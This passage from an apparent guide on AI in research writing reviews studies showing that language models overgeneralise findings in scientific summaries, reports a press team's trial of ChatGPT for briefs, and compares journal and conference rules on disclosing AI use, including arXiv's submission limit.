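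The question about 48 hours is like the exam's questions about unexplained decisions. Participants in Payan and colleagues' study thought that searching questions about minor details gave better evidence of understanding than questions about a paper's motivation or importance, which almost anyone can answer after reading the abstract. In ordinary peer review the authors reply in writing, so a model can answer for them, as seems to have happened with two of Shah's authors. A plausible reply is therefore weak evidence, and a reply that cites something checkable, such as a pilot study or a setting in the messaging software, is much better. If the reply leaves real doubt, the editor can arrange a call, which an anonymous reviewer can't.

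The same checks work for a manuscript in awkward English, which may turn out to be the better paper. A reviewer who can't follow a sentence should ask what it means, without lowering the score for the evidence. The comments should be just as specific when the English is excellent. "Please explain why 21 of the invited patients don't appear in the trial" is more useful than "This reads like ChatGPT", which gives the authors nothing to answer.

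## Explaining results to readers outside the field

Most people who hear about a study never see its tables, so they can't check an abstract against them as a reviewer can. They read a plain-language summary, a press release or a short news item, or they ask a chatbot. Language models write such texts easily, but the phrases they might cut to make a finding easier to read, such as "through 26 weeks" or "compared with placebo", are often the ones that limit it.

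### What a summary has to keep

A summary can leave out nearly all of a study's method and still be fair. But readers who might act on the result need to know who took part, how large the effect was, how sure the researchers are and what they didn't test.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Young people with type 2 diabetes who took the drug weekly, at either of two doses, had better blood sugar control through 26 weeks than those on a placebo, but the drug had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A reader of that summary wouldn't know that the drug was compared with a placebo, not another drug, or that the result covers only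 half a year.

*FactPICO* (2024) examined plain-language summaries of medical trials by GPT-4 and two weaker models. The models explained treatments and outcomes more accurately than they explained who took part, what the treatment was compared with and how strong the evidence was. A lay reader is unlikely to notice if any of the last three is missing.

### How often models broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee measured this on a large scale. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Coders then looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in the originals and the summaries:

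- A generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no "some" or "many", such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".
- A result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied.
- A recommendation to do something.

The table shows the share of texts with at least one such conclusion, for the 100 medical abstracts and a selection of the models.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
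| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |

The models rarely narrowed claims. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims in 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed them in three. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse, with the exception of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reason is unknown, but Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one.

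One group of researchers recommends Claude for summarising research because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries generalised the findings twice as often as the abstracts did, and about as often as those of ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers count among the models that overgeneralise. Claude's difference from the abstracts fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and ChatGPT-4.5's just passed it.

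Some headline figures also need restating in plainer terms. Peters and Chin-Yee write that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but 39 is an odds ratio. Broad conclusions appeared in 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts, so the summaries were about four and a half times as likely to contain one.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human writers, using *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new articles for doctors. The human summaries were not detectably broader than the articles. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion that the human ones had, which doesn't mean they contained one 4.85 times as often. If 40% of the human summaries had contained one, about 76% of the models' summaries would have. That is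 still a large gap, but *Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison. A university press office has more reason to exaggerate, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test one.

The study's biggest weakness is that it treats any broadening of a claim as an error. "Coffee does not increase extra heartbeats" is a normal way to summarise a trial in which it didn't, and the coders didn't judge whether the evidence justified the wider claim. The coding can also miss the most serious part of a change. One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The study lists this as a change of tense, but the new wording also turns an association into a causal claim.

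All ten models are now old. The closest tests of 2026 models cover longer texts, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that research reports by current systems still overstate their sources. Questions that asked for a choice and requests for an overview of a topic were especially risky. In an overview, a system could stretch one finding to cover the whole topic. Journalists ask for roughly this kind of overview when preparing a background piece.

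*ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a hand check of five papers written by AI systems. The numbers were almost always right. In three of the papers, the checkers found no errors among 345 numbers but four among 99 claims. The errors that remained were typically claims about a wider class of methods or settings than the study had tested. A summary that repeats such a claim word for word matches the paper but is still wrong, so a press officer can't catch the error by comparing the two texts.

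### How readers take a general sentence

Generic sentences would do little harm if readers understood them as narrowly as scientists do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 192 laypeople, defined as people with at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each person rated 18 one-sentence findings on five-point scales. Different people saw the same finding as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge.

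Psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points less. A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics about 0.25 points more widely applicable than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 0.5 points more. These ratings are consistent with the chatbots' tendency to choose broad wording, though they don't show what the chatbots believe.

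The models also differed in what they recommended. When asked how best to report a significant result of medium size, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests that" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. One reason it gave was that the generic was "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the humans.

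Press officers who worry that careful wording will sound weak can use the past tense. Participants took past-tense findings as less general than generics, by 0.36 points, and as very slightly more credible. Findings with "might" or "suggests" scored a little lower for credibility, and several people complained that "might" conveys almost nothing. So "the drug lowered blood pressure in 200 adults" is probably better for the public than "the drug might lower blood pressure".

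### Summaries made from the abstract alone

A chatbot that can't get past a paywall may work from the abstract, and the systems in Singha Roy and colleagues' study opened few of the documents they cited. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, by Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield, examines how relying on abstracts might affect a summary. Thelwall gave the full text of about 14,000 articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model rated how strongly the authors stated their main result in each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion.

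In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion, where authors usually explain what might be wrong with their result. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were about equally strong in every section. So a model given only the abstract of a chemistry paper, for example, could well state the paper's claim too strongly.

This risk is plausible, but Thelwall didn't measure it directly. In the study, one model rated articles from one publisher, and no model summarised anything. When an abstract makes a stronger claim than the discussion, the abstract may also be right and the discussion too cautious.

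There is better evidence that abstracts are often broad to begin with. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI systems, estimates that 52.5% of their abstracts generalize from a finding about a particular model to AI as a class. Its hypothetical example is a study that tests GPT-4o mini with minimal prompting and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 88 of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary science journals contained a broad conclusion by their criteria, compared with 20 of the 100 medical ones. Some of those conclusions were surely justified, but if a press officer pastes in only the abstract, the model lacks the information to identify which.

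### What lay readers understand

Most people cannot understand most research papers, so a summary that overgeneralises slightly may still leave a reader better informed than no summary.

In the largest experiment, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 4,563 people either original or simplified passages from 31 texts, including biomedical papers, and then asked them multiple-choice questions. The results favoured the simplified texts. The researchers work at Google and were testing their own method, which they had designed to preserve as much of the content as possible.

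Health research offers a more demanding comparison, because Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, already provides human-written summaries for the public. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three AI-assisted summaries or three human-written ones. People had used ChatGPT to write the AI-assisted summaries and had checked them.

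| | AI-assisted | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| Average trust rating | 3.98 | 3.91 |
| Readers who thought AI had written or helped write it | 56.3% | 55.4% |

Readers understood and trusted the AI-assisted summaries as much as the others, and couldn't tell them apart. But the researchers had corrected numerical errors in the AI-assisted versions before anyone read them, so the trial offers little evidence about chatbot summaries published unchecked. Both groups scored near 90%, so the questions may also have been too easy to reveal a modest difference.

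Letting readers ask questions may help them understand research more than polishing the text does. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 laypeople read expert-written summaries of three Cochrane reviews. For three other reviews, the same people questioned a GPT-5.2 chatbot, which then wrote each of them a summary based on the conversation. Average comprehension scores were 9.83 with the chatbot and 9.03 without it, and 27 of the 50 people scored higher with it while 13 scored lower.

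Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The people who asked questions also spent longer with the material. Some of the larger drops in score followed conversations in which the chatbot gave speculative answers or moved away from the main findings.

Readers rated the chatbot's summaries higher on all nine qualities, from simplicity to apparent faithfulness, but their ratings barely correlated with how well they understood the summaries. Chan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which readers rated human and machine summaries about equally yet understood the human ones better. Asking people whether they like a summary is therefore a poor way for an office to test whether they understand it.

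Tailoring a summary to its reader also introduced errors. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 wrote summaries with and without a profile of the reader. With the profile, the score for agreement with the abstract fell from 0.98 to 0.95, and the score for whether the medical literature supported the added explanations fell from 0.64 to 0.51. GPT-5.2 also did the scoring, and it checked the explanations against only a few excerpts, so some that scored poorly may be true. Even so, background that the model adds for a beginner needs checking more than what it takes from the paper.

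Making a summary very short can make it harder to read. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' extremely short summaries of papers scored as harder to read than the papers' own abstracts on seven readability formulas, while researchers' summaries scored slightly easier. The formulas are only a rough guide, but a very short summary has no room to explain technical terms that lay readers may well not know.

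None of these experiments asked readers how widely a finding applies. In ReLay, medical annotators chose questions about a study's motivation and results and avoided details of its methods. A reader could answer all of them correctly and still believe that a result from 200 hospital patients applies to everyone. The good comprehension scores are therefore compatible with the high rates of overgeneralisation.

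### The press team at *Science*

Every week, the press team of *Science* and its sister journals sends reporters about five briefs of 250 to 350 words on forthcoming papers. According to CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, the team began testing in December 2023 whether ChatGPT Plus could write them in the house style. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025), Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the year-long test, explains that the team gave ChatGPT papers it had already covered, with three prompts that ranged from a general request to one modelled on the team's template. The writer of each original brief then judged the results.

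*Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* reports that the writers who judged ChatGPT's summaries gave them average scores of 2.26 out of 5 for whether they could blend in with the team's own and 2.14 for whether they were compelling. Only one summary received a 5 on either question, and the writers gave 30 ratings of 1. They complained that ChatGPT confused correlation with causation, overused words such as "groundbreaking" and left out context, such as the fact that soft actuators (flexible parts that move a robot) tend to be very slow.

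Eisenstadt gives the example of a study that found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia. ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". An editor who hadn't read the paper would have had no reason to doubt it.

The judges knew which text was ChatGPT's, had written the competing version themselves and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Eisenstadt defends the choice of judges, arguing that only someone who knows the paper can see that a summary has left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. That is a good argument for expert judges, but the team could have kept them and still hidden which text was ChatGPT's by mixing in unlabelled human briefs by other writers. The models are also two or three years old, and the team has no plans to repeat the test.

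ChatGPT did much better with review articles and commentaries. Eisenstadt's explanation is that a person had already interpreted the research in these articles, so the model only had to condense it. This may be why the Cochrane results look so much better than the *Science* results, since every Cochrane summary starts from a review. It also suggests that authors will get a better press release if they write a plain paragraph about what a new result means and give it to the model with the paper.

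### One finding in two summaries

Here is a faithful summary of the imaginary reminder trial:

> Patients at one clinic who got a text message two days before each appointment missed 12 of every 100 appointments, compared with 19 of every 100 for patients who got the clinic's usual care. The true difference is probably between 2 and 12 missed appointments per 100. The trial left out people without mobile phones, and the researchers did not check whether anyone's health improved.

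And here is an overgeneralised one of the kind a model might write:

> New research shows that text reminders reduce missed appointments by more than a third. They help patients get the treatment they need, and clinics everywhere should introduce them.

| Words in the second summary | What the researchers found | Change of scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Text reminders reduce" | One type of reminder reduced missed appointments at one clinic | From one trial to a general law |
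| "by more than a third" | A fall from 19% to 12%, with a gap of 2 to 12 points | Correct as a relative figure, but the starting level and the uncertainty are gone |
| "patients" | People with mobile phones | From the people studied to everyone |
| "help patients get the treatment they need" | Attendance only | From what they measured to what they hoped for |
| "clinics everywhere should introduce them" | Nothing about cost or other clinics | From a result to a recommendation |

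Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would have caught the first and last changes. They weren't looking for the second or the fourth, which would probably mislead a clinic manager more than the choice of tense. The faithful version is only about 25 words longer, and its sentences are no harder to read.

### A check before release

The work starts before the model writes anything. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study, a short digest of the evidence for and against each claim improved research reports about as much as the full text of the cited documents did. A press officer can prepare something similar in a few minutes with the author's help. The check then goes as follows:

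1. Write down who took part, the size of the effect, its uncertainty and what the researchers didn't test. Give the model this list and the whole paper, and ask for results in the past tense.
2. Look at the subject of each sentence about a result. If it is "patients", "people" or "AI", replace it with the group or system in the study.
3. Look at the verbs. "Reduces", "causes" and "helps" need an experiment behind them. If the researchers only observed people, write "was linked to".
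4. Give both raw figures along with any percentage change.
5. Delete each "should" unless the authors make that recommendation and the results support it.
6. Check the headline separately, because many people will see nothing else.
7. Ask someone outside the field to read the summary and say whom the finding applies to and what remains unknown. If the answer is wrong, change the text, however much the reader liked it.

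## Recording and disclosing the use of AI

Readers of a finished paper cannot see what a model contributed or how carefully the author checked it, so journals and conferences ask authors to describe how they used AI. Many of these rules are recent. *Disclosure is not documentation* (Cwik, 2026) cites an audit of 162 scientific publishers, which found that only about a third had a public policy on authors' use of chatbots by late 2023.

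### Who can be an author

The rules agree that AI can't replace a human author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* rules out listing a chatbot as an author because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICLR's policies for its 2026 conference required a human author even for research produced entirely by a model.

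The people who sign a paper therefore answer for everything in it. ICMJE expects them to be able to say that the paper contains no plagiarism, even in text a model wrote, which is hard if they can't trace where the model's phrasing came from. It also doesn't accept AI-generated material as a primary source. arXiv holds each author individually responsible for the whole paper, and the authors who couldn't answer TMLR's questions about their own work weren't able to take on that responsibility.

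### What to disclose, and where

The rules differ more on the details. The table compares ICMJE's rules with those in Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials*, in ICLR's instructions for its 2027 conference, and in *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, from a journal on the Turkish platform DergiPark.

| Rules | What authors disclose | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
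| ICMJE | Whether and how they used AI to produce the work | The cover letter and the paper |
| Cambridge University Press | AI-generated text | Acknowledgements or a footnote |
| | AI used to collect or analyse data | Methods |
| | AI-generated images | Figure captions |
| ICLR, 2027 | How they used AI, in as much detail as they like | A compulsory section outside the page limit, and partly on the submission form |
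| *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation* | Tool, version, maker, dates, what it did and to which parts | Acknowledgements |

Disclosure rules are most confusing for light polishing. In 2026, ICLR wanted authors to disclose any use of a model. The DergiPark journal exempts basic tools for checking grammar and spelling, but it's unclear whether a chatbot asked to correct grammar is a basic tool. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes grammar correction as generally acceptable, but still calls for editors to ask about AI and authors to answer. An author who polishes a paper with a model and sends it to two journals could have to disclose this to only one of them. It's simplest to disclose every time, since one sentence is enough for grammar correction.

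### Fabricated references and hidden use

After complaints about papers and reviews that language models seemed to have written, ICLR (2025) announced on 19 November 2025 that it would reject without review any paper whose authors had used a model extensively without disclosing it. It would do the same to papers with fabricated references, whether or not the authors had disclosed using a model, because it treats a model's falsehoods as the authors' own breach of its code of ethics.

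The two rules are not equally easy to enforce. ICLR used AI detectors only to choose papers for a closer look, and took action only if a senior reviewer overseeing the paper found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. An author who hid extensive AI use but made no mistakes would probably have gone unpunished.

Fabricated references are much easier to prove. ICLR describes software that extracted each paper's references and searched for them in several databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) without review that year. That figure includes other violations, but the organisers say fabricated references partly explain why it was so high.

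In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for researchers who submit careless AI-written work, according to Gault (2026), a reporter for the news site 404 Media. ICMJE sets no fixed penalty but warns that editors may treat hidden AI use as misconduct in some circumstances.

### Why one line says little

An author can satisfy many of these rules with "AI was used during manuscript preparation". Cwik's objection is that this sentence fits both someone who corrected a few commas and someone who had a model write the literature review. Cwik separates disclosure, a brief statement that the author used AI, from documentation, a record of what happened, and proposes two levels of detail. These are the main fields:

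| Field | For light language help | For drafting, translation, analysis or literature work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Name | Name, maker, version and means of access |
| Date | Approximate | Exact date or period |
| Task | "Language editing" | The specific task |
| Material given | No sensitive data | Its source, its sensitivity and anything removed |
| Prompt | Not needed | The prompt, a redacted version or its type |
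| Output used | Authors reviewed it | What they accepted, changed and rejected |
| Checks | A person checked it | How they checked facts, citations or code |
| Effect on the paper | The stage of writing | Any influence on arguments, methods or conclusions |

Putting translation in the second group makes sense, since translating a claim can change it. The scheme is one person's proposal, though, and nobody has tested whether authors would find it too much work or editors would find it useful.

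One published disclosure comes close to the fuller version. In *Natural Products in Hashimoto’s Thyroiditis*, Szydlarska, Ciechomska and colleagues (2026) name the model (GPT-5.6 Sol), the month (September 2026) and the model's tasks, which included refining search terms, sorting the literature, and translating and condensing text. They ran the searches and chose the studies themselves, checked every claim, number and reference, and kept the prompts in case the journal asks for them.

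Because the statement is specific, a reader can check it against the rest of the paper, which would not be possible with "AI was used during manuscript preparation". The researchers finished searching the databases on 24 August, but they report using the model to help with the search terms in September. They may have given the month in which they last used it.

A specific statement can also be short. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) urges mathematics journals to require detailed disclosure. The essay opens by listing four small tasks done by GPT-5.6 Sol, including recalling words from their definitions, and adds that a human wrote all the text. Avasthi (2026) begins a blog post by admitting to ranting at Claude, letting it organise the complaints into a post, and then arguing with it and revising the draft. Both statements give readers a good idea of where the ideas came from.

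### A record for the reminder trial

The authors of the imaginary reminder trial could write:

> The authors used AI tools to improve the manuscript and take full responsibility for its content.

Or they could write:

> In September 2026 we used Claude Opus 5.5 to correct the English of the discussion and to draft the paragraph on earlier trials from our notes. We compared each correction with our original sentence. We checked the drafted paragraph against the cited papers and rewrote a sentence that misreported a trial of telephone reminders. We gave the model no patient data.

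The second statement is easy to write if the authors have kept a record, and nearly impossible six months later if they haven't. The record needs only a line for each task:

| Task | Material given | Output used | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the English of the discussion | The discussion and a list of its claims | 14 of 19 suggested edits | First author compared each edit with the original |
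| Draft the paragraph on earlier trials | Notes on Studies A, B and C | Three sentences, plus one that the authors rewrote | Second author opened all three papers |
| Suggest objections a reviewer might raise | Abstract and results | No wording, but the authors added the 31 people without phones | First author counted them in the enrolment log |
| Write a summary for the public | The whole paper | None; it recommended reminders for every clinic | – |

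The third row would be easy to forget because the model left no words in the paper, even though it changed what the authors reported. The specific statement above should probably mention it. The fourth row matters less to readers, but it would help a colleague who plans to ask a model for the same summary. Authors who follow Paper Pilot's approval steps would produce much of this record as they work.

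### How often authors disclose

*How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters on manuscripts submitted to the *JAMA* Network and *BMJ* journals, in which only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI. At the *JAMA* Network, the most common disclosed use was correcting or refining language (68%).

Far more authors than that use models. Even if only 19% of the submissions were assisted, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate for biomedical papers in 2023, fewer than a third of users disclosed it. At the 2025 level of 77%, about one in 13 did. The comparison is rough, because these journals may attract authors who use models less than average, and some authors probably thought that grammar correction didn't count. Similarly, about a third of users reported disclosing in a survey in eating-disorder research that Cwik cites.

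### The case against disclosure

Because so many authors don't disclose their use of AI, an honest author may reasonably wonder what they would gain by disclosing theirs. A reviewer who dislikes AI could mark a paper down for the statement alone. That would hurt second-language authors most, since they seem to rely on models more and would have more to disclose.

ICLR's compulsory section on AI use is a good answer to the stigma of disclosure, because a statement that appears in every paper singles nobody out. Detail also helps, since "We corrected the English" removes the suspicion that a model wrote the argument. It helps less when a model did draft the argument, because the detail gives a hostile reviewer grounds for criticism.

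Enforcement is also uneven. ICLR acted on authors only when a person found concrete evidence. The organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track worked with the makers of the detector Pangram and rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. They asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123. They ran several analyses to rule out large numbers of false alarms, but a text that passed at ICLR could still be rejected at NeurIPS.

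The behavior of peer reviewers shows that a written policy can fail to stop people from using AI. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, some reviewers were barred from using language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of them admitted in an anonymous survey to using one anyway. The conference caught 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers in response, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). If the survey was representative, the conference caught every offender only if the ban covered about 2,250 of its more than 17,000 reviewers. Authors may behave differently, but they have at least as much reason to hide their use of AI.

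The best reply is that a record doesn't depend on detection. A record can't catch a liar, who will keep none or invent one, but it does protect an honest author whom a detector flags by mistake. The researchers behind those 123 NeurIPS submissions needed to show how they had worked, and dated notes, early drafts and saved prompts are a good way to do that.

Even if a model's involvement reveals little about the quality of the research, as Bresnahan argues, a specific account of how the model was used helps a reviewer decide what to check. If a model drafted the methods section, the reviewer needs to compare the settings reported there with the code. If it only corrected the English, the reviewer can spend that time on something else.

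### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Disclosure does not limit the number of papers submitted. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards, but says that many submissions now fail these conditions. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls these limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice for using AI.

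The reasoning is that people could once write only so many papers, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only the rare author who wrote far more than usual. AI has removed that limit.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
| --- | --- |
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, with the limit | 42,152 |

The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault quotes arXiv as describing a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in sets of papers cut from a single study. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers, which can delay good papers by days or weeks.

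October's submissions, reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), set a record and were about 4% above September's. One month is too short to judge the limit, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. If everyone kept to two papers, at least 21,076 people submitted in October. A limit on each person can restrain the few who submit a great many papers, but not growth in the number of people submitting.

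The limit is also easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every co-author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have co-authors take turns submitting.

Avasthi objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science enters the record each month, when researchers with AI tools can get from one question to the next in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an author loses a place when a moderator wrongly declines a good paper. These are real drawbacks, and the limit applies equally to careful and careless prolific authors. Without it, however, moderators' time would still be scarce, and everyone would face delays, including people who submit one paper a year. The limit shifts the burden to prolific authors, mostly those who work alone, because they have no co-author to submit the third paper.
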